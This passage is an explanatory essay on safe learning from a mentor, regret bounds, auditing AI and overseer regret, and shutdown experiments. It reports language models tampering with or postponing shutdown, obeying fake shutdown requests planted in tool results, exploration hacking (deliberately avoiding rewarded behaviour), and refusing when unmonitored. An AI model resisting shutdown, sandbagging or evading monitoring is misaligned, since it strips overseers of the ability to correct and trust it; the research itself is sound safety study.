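Suppose *L* is 1, there are a million rounds and 2,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. Even if it asks in a different section each time, it must guess in the other 1,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It then makes about 250,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 1 in 8,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in a trillion, although the mentor always avoids it.

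The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. With one section per round, each mistake would be so slight that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe at least 61% of the time. But if the query rate goes to zero, an adversary can always choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries and more slowly than the number of rounds. Worst-case regret then goes to 1, the highest possible value, even if the agent knows *L* and sees every input in advance.

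### Conditions on the mentor's policy

The mentor's policy in this construction gives an unrelated answer for each section. Plaut and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple in one of two senses.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules that stop a machine whenever its temperature is above some cut-off has VC dimension 1. For any one temperature, the cut-off can be set to give either answer, but for two temperatures, no cut-off stops the machine at the lower one and lets it run at the higher one. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

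The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time, even though some policy in the class is always right. It is infinite for the cut-off rules, because the adversary can always pick a temperature between the highest one known to be acceptable and the lowest one known to be too hot, and declare the learner's answer wrong.

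An adversary needs precise control over the inputs to do this. Inputs are *σ-smooth* if no region of the input space is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, for example, a region that covers 1% of the space has at most a 10% chance of containing the next input. When inputs are σ-smooth, the adversary can influence where they fall but can't keep placing them in an ever narrower gap.

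The positive result requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. These conditions also make ordinary online learning possible. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when no mistake is catastrophic, it can also learn the class when some mistakes are, provided it has a mentor and local generalization holds.

### The algorithm

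The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Here Hedge gives weights to whole policies instead of single actions. At the start, the agent replaces the mentor's policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each one the same weight. Each round then has up to four steps:

1. With a fixed probability *p*, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
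2. If it did not query, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It measures the distance from the current input to the nearest recorded input where the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that distance is greater than a threshold *r*, it queries the mentor, follows the answer and records it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

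Suppose inputs are single numbers, *r* is 0.05, and the record has two entries: the mentor let a process continue at 0.30 and stopped it at 0.60. The next input is 0.58. If the chosen policy proposes stopping, the agent stops the process, because the mentor stopped it at 0.60, which is 0.02 away and within *r*. If the policy proposes continuing, the agent asks for help, because the nearest case in which the mentor continued is 0.28 away. The agent therefore acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in a similar past case.

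The proof is written for two actions. With more than two, the agent can learn separately for each action whether the mentor would take it.

### Few mistakes, each of them small

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, where a mistake is a round in which the agent acts differently from the mentor. With random queries, the expected number is at most 2 ln *K*/*p*² plus the number made by the best of the *K* policies on the list.

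The familiarity check lets the agent act alone only if the mentor took the same action at an input no more than *r* away. By local generalization, each mistake therefore lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *Lr*.

These limits can be multiplied because a difference between products of probabilities is never larger than the sum of the differences, if every factor in one product is at least as large as its counterpart in the other. For example, 1 × 1 exceeds 0.9 × 0.9 by 0.19, while the differences add up to 0.2. So if *M* is the number of mistakes,

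$$R_T\;\le\;L\,r\,M.$$

Plaut and colleagues set *r* to *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)) and *p* to *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)) so that *r* shrinks faster than *M* grows. The table shows the result for one-dimensional inputs, *L* = 1 and a policy class with Littlestone dimension 1, using the constants in the proof.

| Horizon | Rounds with a random query | Mistakes, at most | Risk per mistake, at most | Total regret, at most |
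|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 2,963 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 3.2% | 43,446 | 1 in a million | 0.043 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 572,620 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0057 |

As the horizon grows, the agent may make more mistakes, but its total chance of catastrophe still gets closer to the mentor's. The same bound holds for the sum of payoffs, so it also applies to harms that accumulate instead of ending everything at once.

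The agent must know the horizon from the start, since both *r* and *p* depend on it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it could avoid this by restarting the algorithm with longer and longer horizons, a standard technique in online learning. But the total chance of catastrophe would then not go to zero, because the agent would be less careful in the early, shorter stages, and later stages can't undo the risk it took earlier.

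### How quickly the guarantee weakens

For inputs with *n* dimensions, the general rates are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\!\Big(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{queries}]=O\!\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^{\,n}\Big)\Big),$$

where *d* is the VC or Littlestone dimension and *D* is the greatest distance between two inputs. The factor 1/σ matters only in the case with smooth inputs. The table gives values for a million rounds. The last column leaves out constants and sets *d*, *L* and σ to 1.

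| Dimensions | Distance treated as familiar (*r*) | Rounds with a random query | Regret expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 53% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 72% | 7.2 |

Regret cannot exceed 1, but the expression reaches about 1.9 in three dimensions, so the bound is useless in three or more dimensions. In ten dimensions, the expression falls below 1 only after more than 10^41 rounds. The agent also remains dependent on the mentor, because its rate of random queries falls as *T*^(−1/42) and would take 10^42 rounds to reach 10%.

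This happens because the number of past cases needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Covering a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about ten points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about ten billion. A language model's internal representations have thousands of dimensions, although the inputs it receives in practice may occupy a much simpler part of that space.

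Computation is another obstacle. For smooth inputs, the list of policies may need up to (41/*r*^*n*)^*d* entries, and the running time is at least proportional to the list's length times the number of rounds. In one dimension, with a million rounds, the limit is 410,000 policies if *d* is 1 and more than 10^56 if *d* is 10.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The product objective measures only safety, but designers also want the agent to do its task. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn a high reward in an environment that has irreversible actions and never resets. A year later, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's, using the kind of regret that counts the full loss from entering Hell in the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

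The proof consists of three reductions. Each turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. *From constant feedback to queries.* Start with a learning rule that finds out the mentor's action after every round, and let it learn only in *k* randomly chosen rounds on average. If it makes at most *R*(*k*) mistakes over *k* rounds with constant feedback, it makes at most (*T*/*k*)*R*(*k*) on average over all *T* rounds.
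2. *From queries to avoiding catastrophe.* Add the familiarity check with threshold *r*. Each mistake now adds a risk of at most *Lr*, so the total is at most *Lr* times the number of mistakes.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to reward.* Leave the algorithm as it is. If its total safety regret is at most *g*, its reward regret is at most (*T* + 1)*g*, with rewards between 0 and 1.

For a million rounds, one-dimensional inputs and *L* = 1, the recommended settings are *k* ≈ 31,600 and *r* = 0.001. With a Littlestone dimension of 1, a suitable rule makes at most one mistake under constant feedback, so the agent makes at most about 32 mistakes. The safety regret is then at most 0.032, and the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the highest possible reward. The original algorithm's bound on safety regret here was 0.30. The newer algorithm has a slower asymptotic rate, *T*^(−1/4) instead of *T*^(−1/3),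 but the original overtakes it only at extremely long horizons.

The third reduction works because the safety guarantee covers far more than avoiding real disasters, which an agent could do while achieving very little. The agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chance of reaching particular groups of states. The guarantee then implies that the agent is not much less likely than the mentor to reach any group of states. In each round, the agent's situation is worth at most *g* less on average than the mentor's, so the total shortfall over *T* rounds is at most *Tg*. The agent's choices of action add at most another *g*.

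Reward regret and the number of queries both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22. With a million rounds and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the bound then allows the agent to lose 53% of the reward, and random queries alone take up 53% of rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent a set of recorded mentor decisions before it starts would help considerably.

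### Other ways to learn from a mentor

Earlier methods make different assumptions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets an agent hand individual decisions to an advisor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has the agent plan for the worst plausible case. Early work on *bandits*, where a learner sees only the payoff of the action it tried, assumed that trials were harmless instead of relying on a mentor.

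| Approach | What the agent needs in advance | Source of safe information | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity check | The mentor's policy class and a measure of distance | A mentor with a fixed policy | Total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true | An advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Average reward approaches the best possible |
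| Pessimistic agent | Lists of world-models and mentor-models that include the true ones | A mentor whose policy is on the list | The agent probably never causes certain kinds of event for the first time |
| Bandit with catastrophes | Overestimates of risk and one action that is always safe | Trials without real consequences | Average loss goes to zero, however severe a catastrophe is |

Kosoy starts from *traps*, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can obtain. She points out that standard algorithms with regret bounds for resettable environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. She assumes an advisor who never takes an action that leads into a trap and who takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent can therefore infer that an action is safe if it thinks the advisor might take it.

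The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates the decision to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, since otherwise one of them could make it delegate forever.

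Kosoy measures time by the *effective horizon*, *H* = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Total regret is of order *H*^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order *H*^(1/4). Kosoy's agent can become much better than its advisor, unlike the agent of Plaut and colleagues. If every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

However, the bound grows with the number of hypotheses, *N*, in proportion to *N*^1.5 apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who acts optimally 10% of the time, the bound on average regret at an effective horizon of a million is at least 2.3, ignoring constants, which is above the maximum possible average regret of 1. The bound also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that the agent could then eventually ask about every state, whereas real situations never repeat exactly.

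*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* makes similar assumptions about the advisor and replaces an earlier requirement that the advisor's most likely action be optimal. It also allows for *corrupt* states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable.

Cohen and Hutter drop the requirement of finitely many states. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, in which the next event may depend on the whole history. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

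Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6 in every model. A new action is worth 0.9 in a model with 90% probability and 0.1 in a model with 6% probability. If β is 0.85, the agent keeps only the more probable model and takes the new action. If β is 0.95, it keeps both models and takes the familiar action, because the new one could be worth only 0.1.

Such an agent would never explore on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor decide. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It asks the mentor for help if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of asking goes to zero.

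The main safety result concerns *unprecedented events*. For any class of events up to a given complexity, designers can choose the set of models so that, for any event in the class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to cause it unless the mentor, acting on the agent's behalf, has already done so. The designers don't have to specify the event. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, however many rounds it lasts. But the agent requires more computation than any real system could perform. The results about reward also give no rates, and they compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so they don't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

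In the bandit approach, each round is either a test, which reveals an action's reward and risk without real consequences, or a deployment, which has consequences but reveals nothing. The learner runs Exp3, the version of Hedge for limited feedback, and tests risky actions more often than safe ones. If an action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the learner always tests it that round instead of deploying it. This keeps the bound independent of how bad a catastrophe would be, but the regret and the number of tests both grow as *T*^(5/6), so the average loss goes to zero while the permitted total keeps growing. The method also needs a good overestimate of each risk, which is hard to get for a kind of failure that has never occurred.

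### Questions from the AI and orders from the overseer

In all of these methods, the agent decides when to involve a human. A shutdown order comes from the overseer, often when the agent has not asked for anything. An agent that always asks for help in unfamiliar situations could still ignore a shutdown order in a situation it considers familiar.

Designers could include the order in the input and have the mentor show the agent that it should obey. The guarantee then covers refusals, but only if the distance measure gives enough weight to the order. In the ten-dimensional case above, the agent treats inputs up to 0.27 apart as similar. Suppose an order changes the input by 0.2, and the mentor has previously let the task continue in the same situation without an order. If the chosen policy proposes continuing despite the order, the agent does so without asking for help. If ignoring the order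 has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, local generalization holds only if *L* is at least 2.5. The regret bound rises in proportion to *L*.

Cohen and Hutter's result on unprecedented events comes closer to a direct guarantee of deference. If nobody has ever given the agent a shutdown order, then obeying one and refusing one are both unprecedented. If the result covers both events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably do neither and leave the decision to the mentor. But if the mentor, acting for the agent, ever overrides an order, perhaps because it was a false alarm, refusal has a precedent and the result no longer rules it out.

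Overseers can't rely only on stepping in themselves. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take them. A surgeon might operate safely for years without being able to spot every dangerous plan a machine could propose. Questions from the AI help with dangers the overseer would miss, but shutdown orders are still useful when the AI is wrongly confident.

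The mentor must also be safe, because regret only compares the agent with the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round has a 63% chance of causing one over a million rounds, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. The mentor must also stay consistent under a heavy workload, because the model assumes that the mentor's policy never changes from tiredness or from anything the AI says. In one dimension, the original algorithm makes about 100,000 random queries in a million rounds, which at one minute each is about ten months of full-time work for one person.

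The familiarity check must also be reliable. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm requires perfect distance measurements and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. If a detector missed one in every 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, an agent that met 10,000 of them would act on about ten without asking for help. The limit on the harm from a single mistake would not apply to those ten.

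Finally, the theorems describe an agent that runs the algorithm faithfully. The agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes a payoff, so it lacks the reason to defer that a payoff gap would give it, and it asks only because the algorithm requires it. A trained model with goals of its own might recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and still not ask, especially if it expects the mentor to stop it. Engineers could run the familiarity check in a separate program that holds back the model's actions until the mentor answers. The model would have to be unable to disable or bypass that program, just as with hard-coded shutdown.

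## Checking whether the AI and the overseer have low regret

Every limit on refusals derived from a regret bound assumes that the learner has low regret. For an AI built on a language model, the grounds for this assumption might be the model's training algorithm, the way the model adapts to earlier rounds, or only its past results.

A training algorithm can have a proven regret bound, but the bound for stochastic gradient descent does not cover neural networks. Even a full proof would cover only the rounds in which training continues.

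Developers often stop updating a model's weights once they deploy it. If the model also keeps no record of earlier rounds, it is as likely to refuse in round 10,000 as in round 1. Suppose it refuses 1% of the time and each refusal loses 0.2. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 20, far below the Hedge bound of 166.5. Over a million rounds it is 2,000, above the Hedge bound of 1,665, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A good record over a limited period therefore doesn't show that a model is a no-regret learner.

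A model with fixed weights can still adapt if its prompt contains the history of earlier rounds, and it may then act as if it followed a learning rule. Researchers have tested whether such a rule has low regret.

### Language models as learners

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) reports an early set of these tests on GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. In each round, the model saw the losses of both actions in all earlier rounds and gave the probability that it would choose each action next. The prompt instructed the model to use this history but did not explain how or mention regret. Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a linear or periodic trend. The models also played repeated games against each other, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

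In most of these tests, regret per round fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. The models' explanations of their choices tended to involve adding up or averaging past results and then randomising, much as Hedge does.

Park and colleagues also fitted total regret to a power of the number of rounds, where an exponent below 1 suggests sublinear regret. Over 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o had an exponent of about 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a tuned algorithm of the same type as Hedge. Cutting average regret to a tenth takes about 316 times as many rounds at an exponent of 0.6, and more than four million times as many at 0.85. GPT-4o saw only the total loss of each action in this test, and Park and colleagues found that models can perform worse with such summaries than with the full history.

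A test over a few hundred rounds can't establish that regret per round goes to zero. For example, if total regret after *t* rounds is 1 + 0.1*t*, the average falls in every round and the fitted exponent is below 1, but the average never drops below 0.1.

Park and colleagues also found simple sequences on which GPT-4 failed. When the better action alternated in a fixed pattern, the model recognised the pattern and did well. When they added noise to a similar pattern, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also could not reject it when an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model made more likely and 0 to the other. Against this adversary, a model that always gives one action a 90% probability loses 9 per round on average. The better fixed action would have lost at most 5 per round on average, so the model's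 regret is at least 4 per round.

These models are now old, but later work found related weaknesses. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models on tasks that included bandit problems. The models explored too little and often failed to act on what they had worked out. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases they still picked the best action found so far instead of exploring further. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and follow that reasoning more often.

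*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes regret minimisation as still unsolved for current language models. It bases this claim on earlier studies, so the claim is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The paper extends a training method from Park and colleagues that penalises a model directly for its regret. In their experiments, models trained this way had sublinear regret on the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed.

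### How much history a model can use

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) ask when such a predictor leads to low regret. In their setting, each token is the other player's next move, and the learner chooses its action in response to the prediction.

A learner that always plays the best response to its prediction is deterministic, so an opponent can exploit it. Mohri and colleagues therefore have the learner choose each action *a* with probability proportional to exp(√*T* × *U*(*a*)), where *U*(*a*) is the action's predicted payoff and *T* is the number of rounds. When the predictor mostly counts past moves, this rule closely resembles Hedge and has sublinear regret.

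In the monitoring game from the first section, suppose the overseer has monitored 6 of the first 10 rounds and the horizon is 100. The predictor adds one imaginary monitored round and one imaginary unmonitored round, so it gives monitoring a probability of 7/12. Deferring then has a predicted payoff of 0.58 and refusing has 0.42, and the AI defers with probability 84%.

Mohri and colleagues prove that a tiny change to a model's predictions can give it low regret if the model can use the whole history. This is not always true if the model can use only a limited number of recent moves, because some such models are far from every low-regret model with the same limit. Extending the history from *L* moves to *L*′ allows a repair, but the resulting bound on regret per round is of order 1/√(*L*′ − *L*), which doesn't fall as the horizon grows. With 10,000 extra moves, the bound is about 0.01, ignoring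 constants. At a payoff gap of 0.2, this permits refusals in 5% of rounds indefinitely. A real agent may also use hundreds of tokens to record one round, so its context window holds far fewer rounds than tokens.

### Inferring regret from a log

In these experiments, the researchers set the payoffs. Someone who studies a real decision-maker usually has only a log of past behaviour and must infer the payoffs. Economists have this problem with auctions, since they see the bids but not what each bidder thinks the item is worth.

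Hartline describes a solution that Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos published in 2015. Let *v* be the bidder's value for the item and *r* an upper limit on the bidder's regret per round. For each alternative bid *z*, the log and the auction rules show how many more items the bidder won per round than it would have won by always bidding *z*, written Δ*x*(*z*), and how much more it paid, written Δ*p*(*z*). Regret of at most *r* then requires

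$$v\,\Delta x(z)-\Delta p(z)\;\ge\;-r \qquad\text{for every } z.$$

Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of value *v* and regret *r*. The remaining pairs form the *rationalizable set*, which contains every pair consistent with the log. An analyst who wants a single estimate can pick the value from the pair with the least regret.

Noam Nisan and Gali Noti used a related method in 2017, assuming that values which imply less regret are more likely. According to Hartline, they applied it to several datasets from experiments with human subjects, and it predicted better than classical models. This is indirect evidence that people act somewhat like low-regret learners when they bid, but it doesn't show how low their regret is. It also may not carry over to overseers, because a bidder soon finds out whether a bid won and what it cost, while an overseer who skips an inspection may never learn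 what it would have found.

We can treat an AI's log similarly. Suppose the AI gets approval worth 1 when it defers and finishes a task worth *v* when it successfully refuses. A refusal succeeds only if the overseer isn't monitoring. Over 100 rounds, the overseer monitors 60 times, and the AI refuses 10 times and succeeds in 8 of them.

| Behaviour | Approvals | Tasks finished by refusing | Total payoff |
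|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 90 | 8 | 90 + 8*v* |
| Always defer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 40 | 40*v* |

Comparing the first row with the other two gives

$$r\ge\frac{10-8v}{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\ge\frac{32v-90}{100}.$$

If the AI has no positive regret, *v* is between 1.25 and about 2.81. If its regret could be as high as 0.05 per round, *v* could be between about 0.63 and 2.97. At *v* = 0.7, deferring is better in every round and the ten refusals are mistakes, which should become rarer as the AI learns more. At *v* = 2.5, the AI gains by refusing whenever nobody is monitoring, and it may get better at finding those rounds as it learns more. The log is consistent with both values, and the least-regret rule gives *v* = 2.5. So an overseer can't tell from this log whether deferring benefits the AI.

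The example also assumes that the AI cares only about approval and finished tasks. Such an assumption is reasonable in auctions because payments are in money and the rules fix how bids affect them. No similar rule fixes an AI's payoffs. The training reward is one candidate, but the trained model may pursue something else. If any payoffs are allowed, every log is consistent with zero regret, since an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes has zero regret whatever it does.

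### Audits for swap regret

Jason Hartline and colleagues propose regret audits for companies that set prices by algorithm. Some pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to collude, so a regulator who reads their code may find no sign of intent to collude. The rule would instead require low swap regret, which a regulator could check from logged prices and sales. Any seller could meet it without knowing its competitors' plans. An audit of external regret would be weaker because a competitor could manipulate an algorithm that passed it.

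The auditor has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't choose. This is possible if the seller tries every price occasionally and the auditor knows the probabilities. Let *k* be the number of prices, *p̄* the highest price, α the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and *r̄* the permitted regret. Hartline gives a test that passes algorithms with regret of at most *r̄* and fails those with regret above 2*r̄*, except with probability δ. It needs a number of rounds of order

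$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^2\log\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

The formula implies that the test would be very difficult to run on an AI that can defer or refuse, because it needs so many rounds and refusals. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the AI tries each action at least 1% of the time, the permitted regret is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the test needs about 15 million rounds, ignoring the constant, and at least 150,000 refusals. If the AI refuses only 0.1% of the time, the test needs about 1.5 billion rounds and at least 1.5 million refusals. Later work by Hartline and colleagues relaxes the assumption that each action has a minimum probability, but an auditor still needs some evidence about what refusing would have earned.

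An audit can also pass some bad algorithms when the auditor doesn't know the payoffs. In a simulation of sellers whose costs the auditor didn't know, prices settled at a level that would have been competitive if costs had been higher, and the audit missed the problem. Similarly, an auditor who chooses whichever payoffs make an AI's regret lowest might accept profitable refusals as good behaviour.

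Auditing the overseer is easier in some respects than auditing the AI. Overseers can state what they want, and they can explore by inspecting at random, which is much safer than having the AI refuse at random. Suppose an overseer in the monitoring game inspects 1,000 of 10,000 rounds at random and finds 20 refusals, for an estimated refusal rate of 2%. Each inspection carries a loss of 1, and each unmonitored refusal a loss of 4. Always trusting would have lost about 0.08 per round, while the overseer lost about 0.17, so the overseer's regret is about 0.09 per round. Without the inspections, nobody could have estimated this regret. The estimate also requires that inspectors recognise every refusal they see and that the overseer has stated the loss from a refusal correctly.

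### Exploration hacking

An AI can also prevent others from learning about an action by never trying it. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate depends on ruling this out.

A model might be able to refuse in two ways, worth 0.5 and 0.4 in training, or defer, which is worth 0.9. If it always picks the better refusal, it has no regret compared with the actions in its log, but its true regret is 0.4 per round. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model based on the rewards for the outputs it produces, so if the model never defers, there is no deferral to reinforce. If it defers once in a million attempts on average, 100,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a deferral.

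Learning rules such as Exp3.P avoid this problem by controlling how the learner explores. But a model that chooses its own outputs may be able to get around such a rule. For example, it could deliberately perform the behaviour that developers want to test badly, so that the auditor underestimates that behaviour's reward.

However, too little exploration isn't evidence of intent. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 attempts by frontier AI agents to train other language models. The agents carried out their chosen training strategies reliably, but changed strategy in only 2.1% of transitions between training runs. When the researchers gave an agent a single instruction partway through, its results were up to 17.44 points better than when it continued by itself on the same budget. These figures don't show that the agents were hiding a better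 strategy, but an overseer could not have learned from the agents' logs alone how well the alternative would have worked.

Auditors can test deference the same way. They can instruct the model to defer, or write a deferring response themselves, and then calculate the reward that response would have received. This measures the reward for an action the model avoids, provided that the auditor thinks of the action and the model doesn't sabotage the demonstration. It doesn't show whether the model would choose that action in deployment.

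### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers can also avoid the problem of unknown payoffs by directly counting how often an AI refuses correction. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple maths problems. Researchers dispute what this result means. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a later analysis that attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

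A model told both to finish a task and to accept shutdown may prioritize the wrong instruction. It might instead avoid shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching a goal. The overseer loses control in both cases, but clearer instructions would be a good remedy only in the first.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would end a training run. Across ten models and eight conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the models often took the shortcut because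 they needed it to finish the task. The 5.1% includes other kinds of shortcut, such as taking another team's budget, so it does not measure how often models refuse shutdown.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown itself on a larger scale in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and noted what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, reject it or ask to check the request's digital signature. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 50 recordings per dataset, for a planned total of 63,000 tests.

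The table shows how often each model postponed shutdown, rejected it, or kept working. The fifth column comes from a smaller experiment without signatures, with 300 responses per model. The last column shows how often a model obeyed a fake shutdown request hidden in a file or database result, when it should have kept working.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signatures | Fake requests obeyed |
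|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.90% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.60% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

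Without signatures, a model can't easily distinguish an overseer's order from an attack, so some refusals may be reasonable caution. Fable 5 was hard to stop with an unsigned request but hard to fool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to stop and easy to fool. The experiment without signatures also left out the instructions that named a trusted operator, so comparing it with the experiment that used signatures doesn't isolate their effect.

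Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every refusal. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the refusals came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. Sometimes the models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the warning included an order to stop.

The reason given for the shutdown also mattered. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen refused 27.5% of requests when the reason was a production incident, but only 2.3% when the reason was that the task had been cancelled. This may be because an AI has less to gain by continuing a cancelled task, but the requests also differed in other ways.

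Some of the rates depend on how Biyani and colleagues scored the responses. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat refusals with a labelled reason, the model accepted the order in words but selected the command to postpone it, which looks more like confusion than resistance. The table also leaves out responses in which a model neither stopped nor continued its task, which made up 6.1% of Fable 5's responses on Terminal-Bench. If ignoring an order counts as refusing it, Fable 5's refusal rate there is about 6% rather than zero.

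The tests also cover only part of the problem. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands, and the models had no chance to prevent a shutdown request. An AI that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score. The models may also have recognised the tests. On average, other language models acting as judges put the probability that a transcript was an evaluation at about 95% or more for the benchmarks and 79% for SWE-chat.

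### What zero refusals can show

Grok 4.6 stopped in all 3,000 of its SWE-bench tests. If the tests were independent and each had the same chance *q* of a refusal, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − *q*)^3,000, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.1%. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the refusal rate. At that rate, 10,000 shutdown requests would produce about ten refusals.

| Independent tests with no refusals | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate | Refusals this allows in 10,000 requests |
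|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

If a single refusal is a catastrophe, keeping the total risk over 10,000 requests below about 1% takes three million tests without a refusal.

Grok's tests were not independent, because they came from only 50 tasks with 60 tests each. If a model always behaved the same way throughout a task, there would effectively be only 50 observations, and the upper bound would be 5.8%, or about 580 refusals in 10,000 requests. The correct bound is probably between this one and the one that assumes independence. Biyani and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which accounts for this clustering. But if no refusal occurs, every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero, which they warn doesn't show that the risk is zero.

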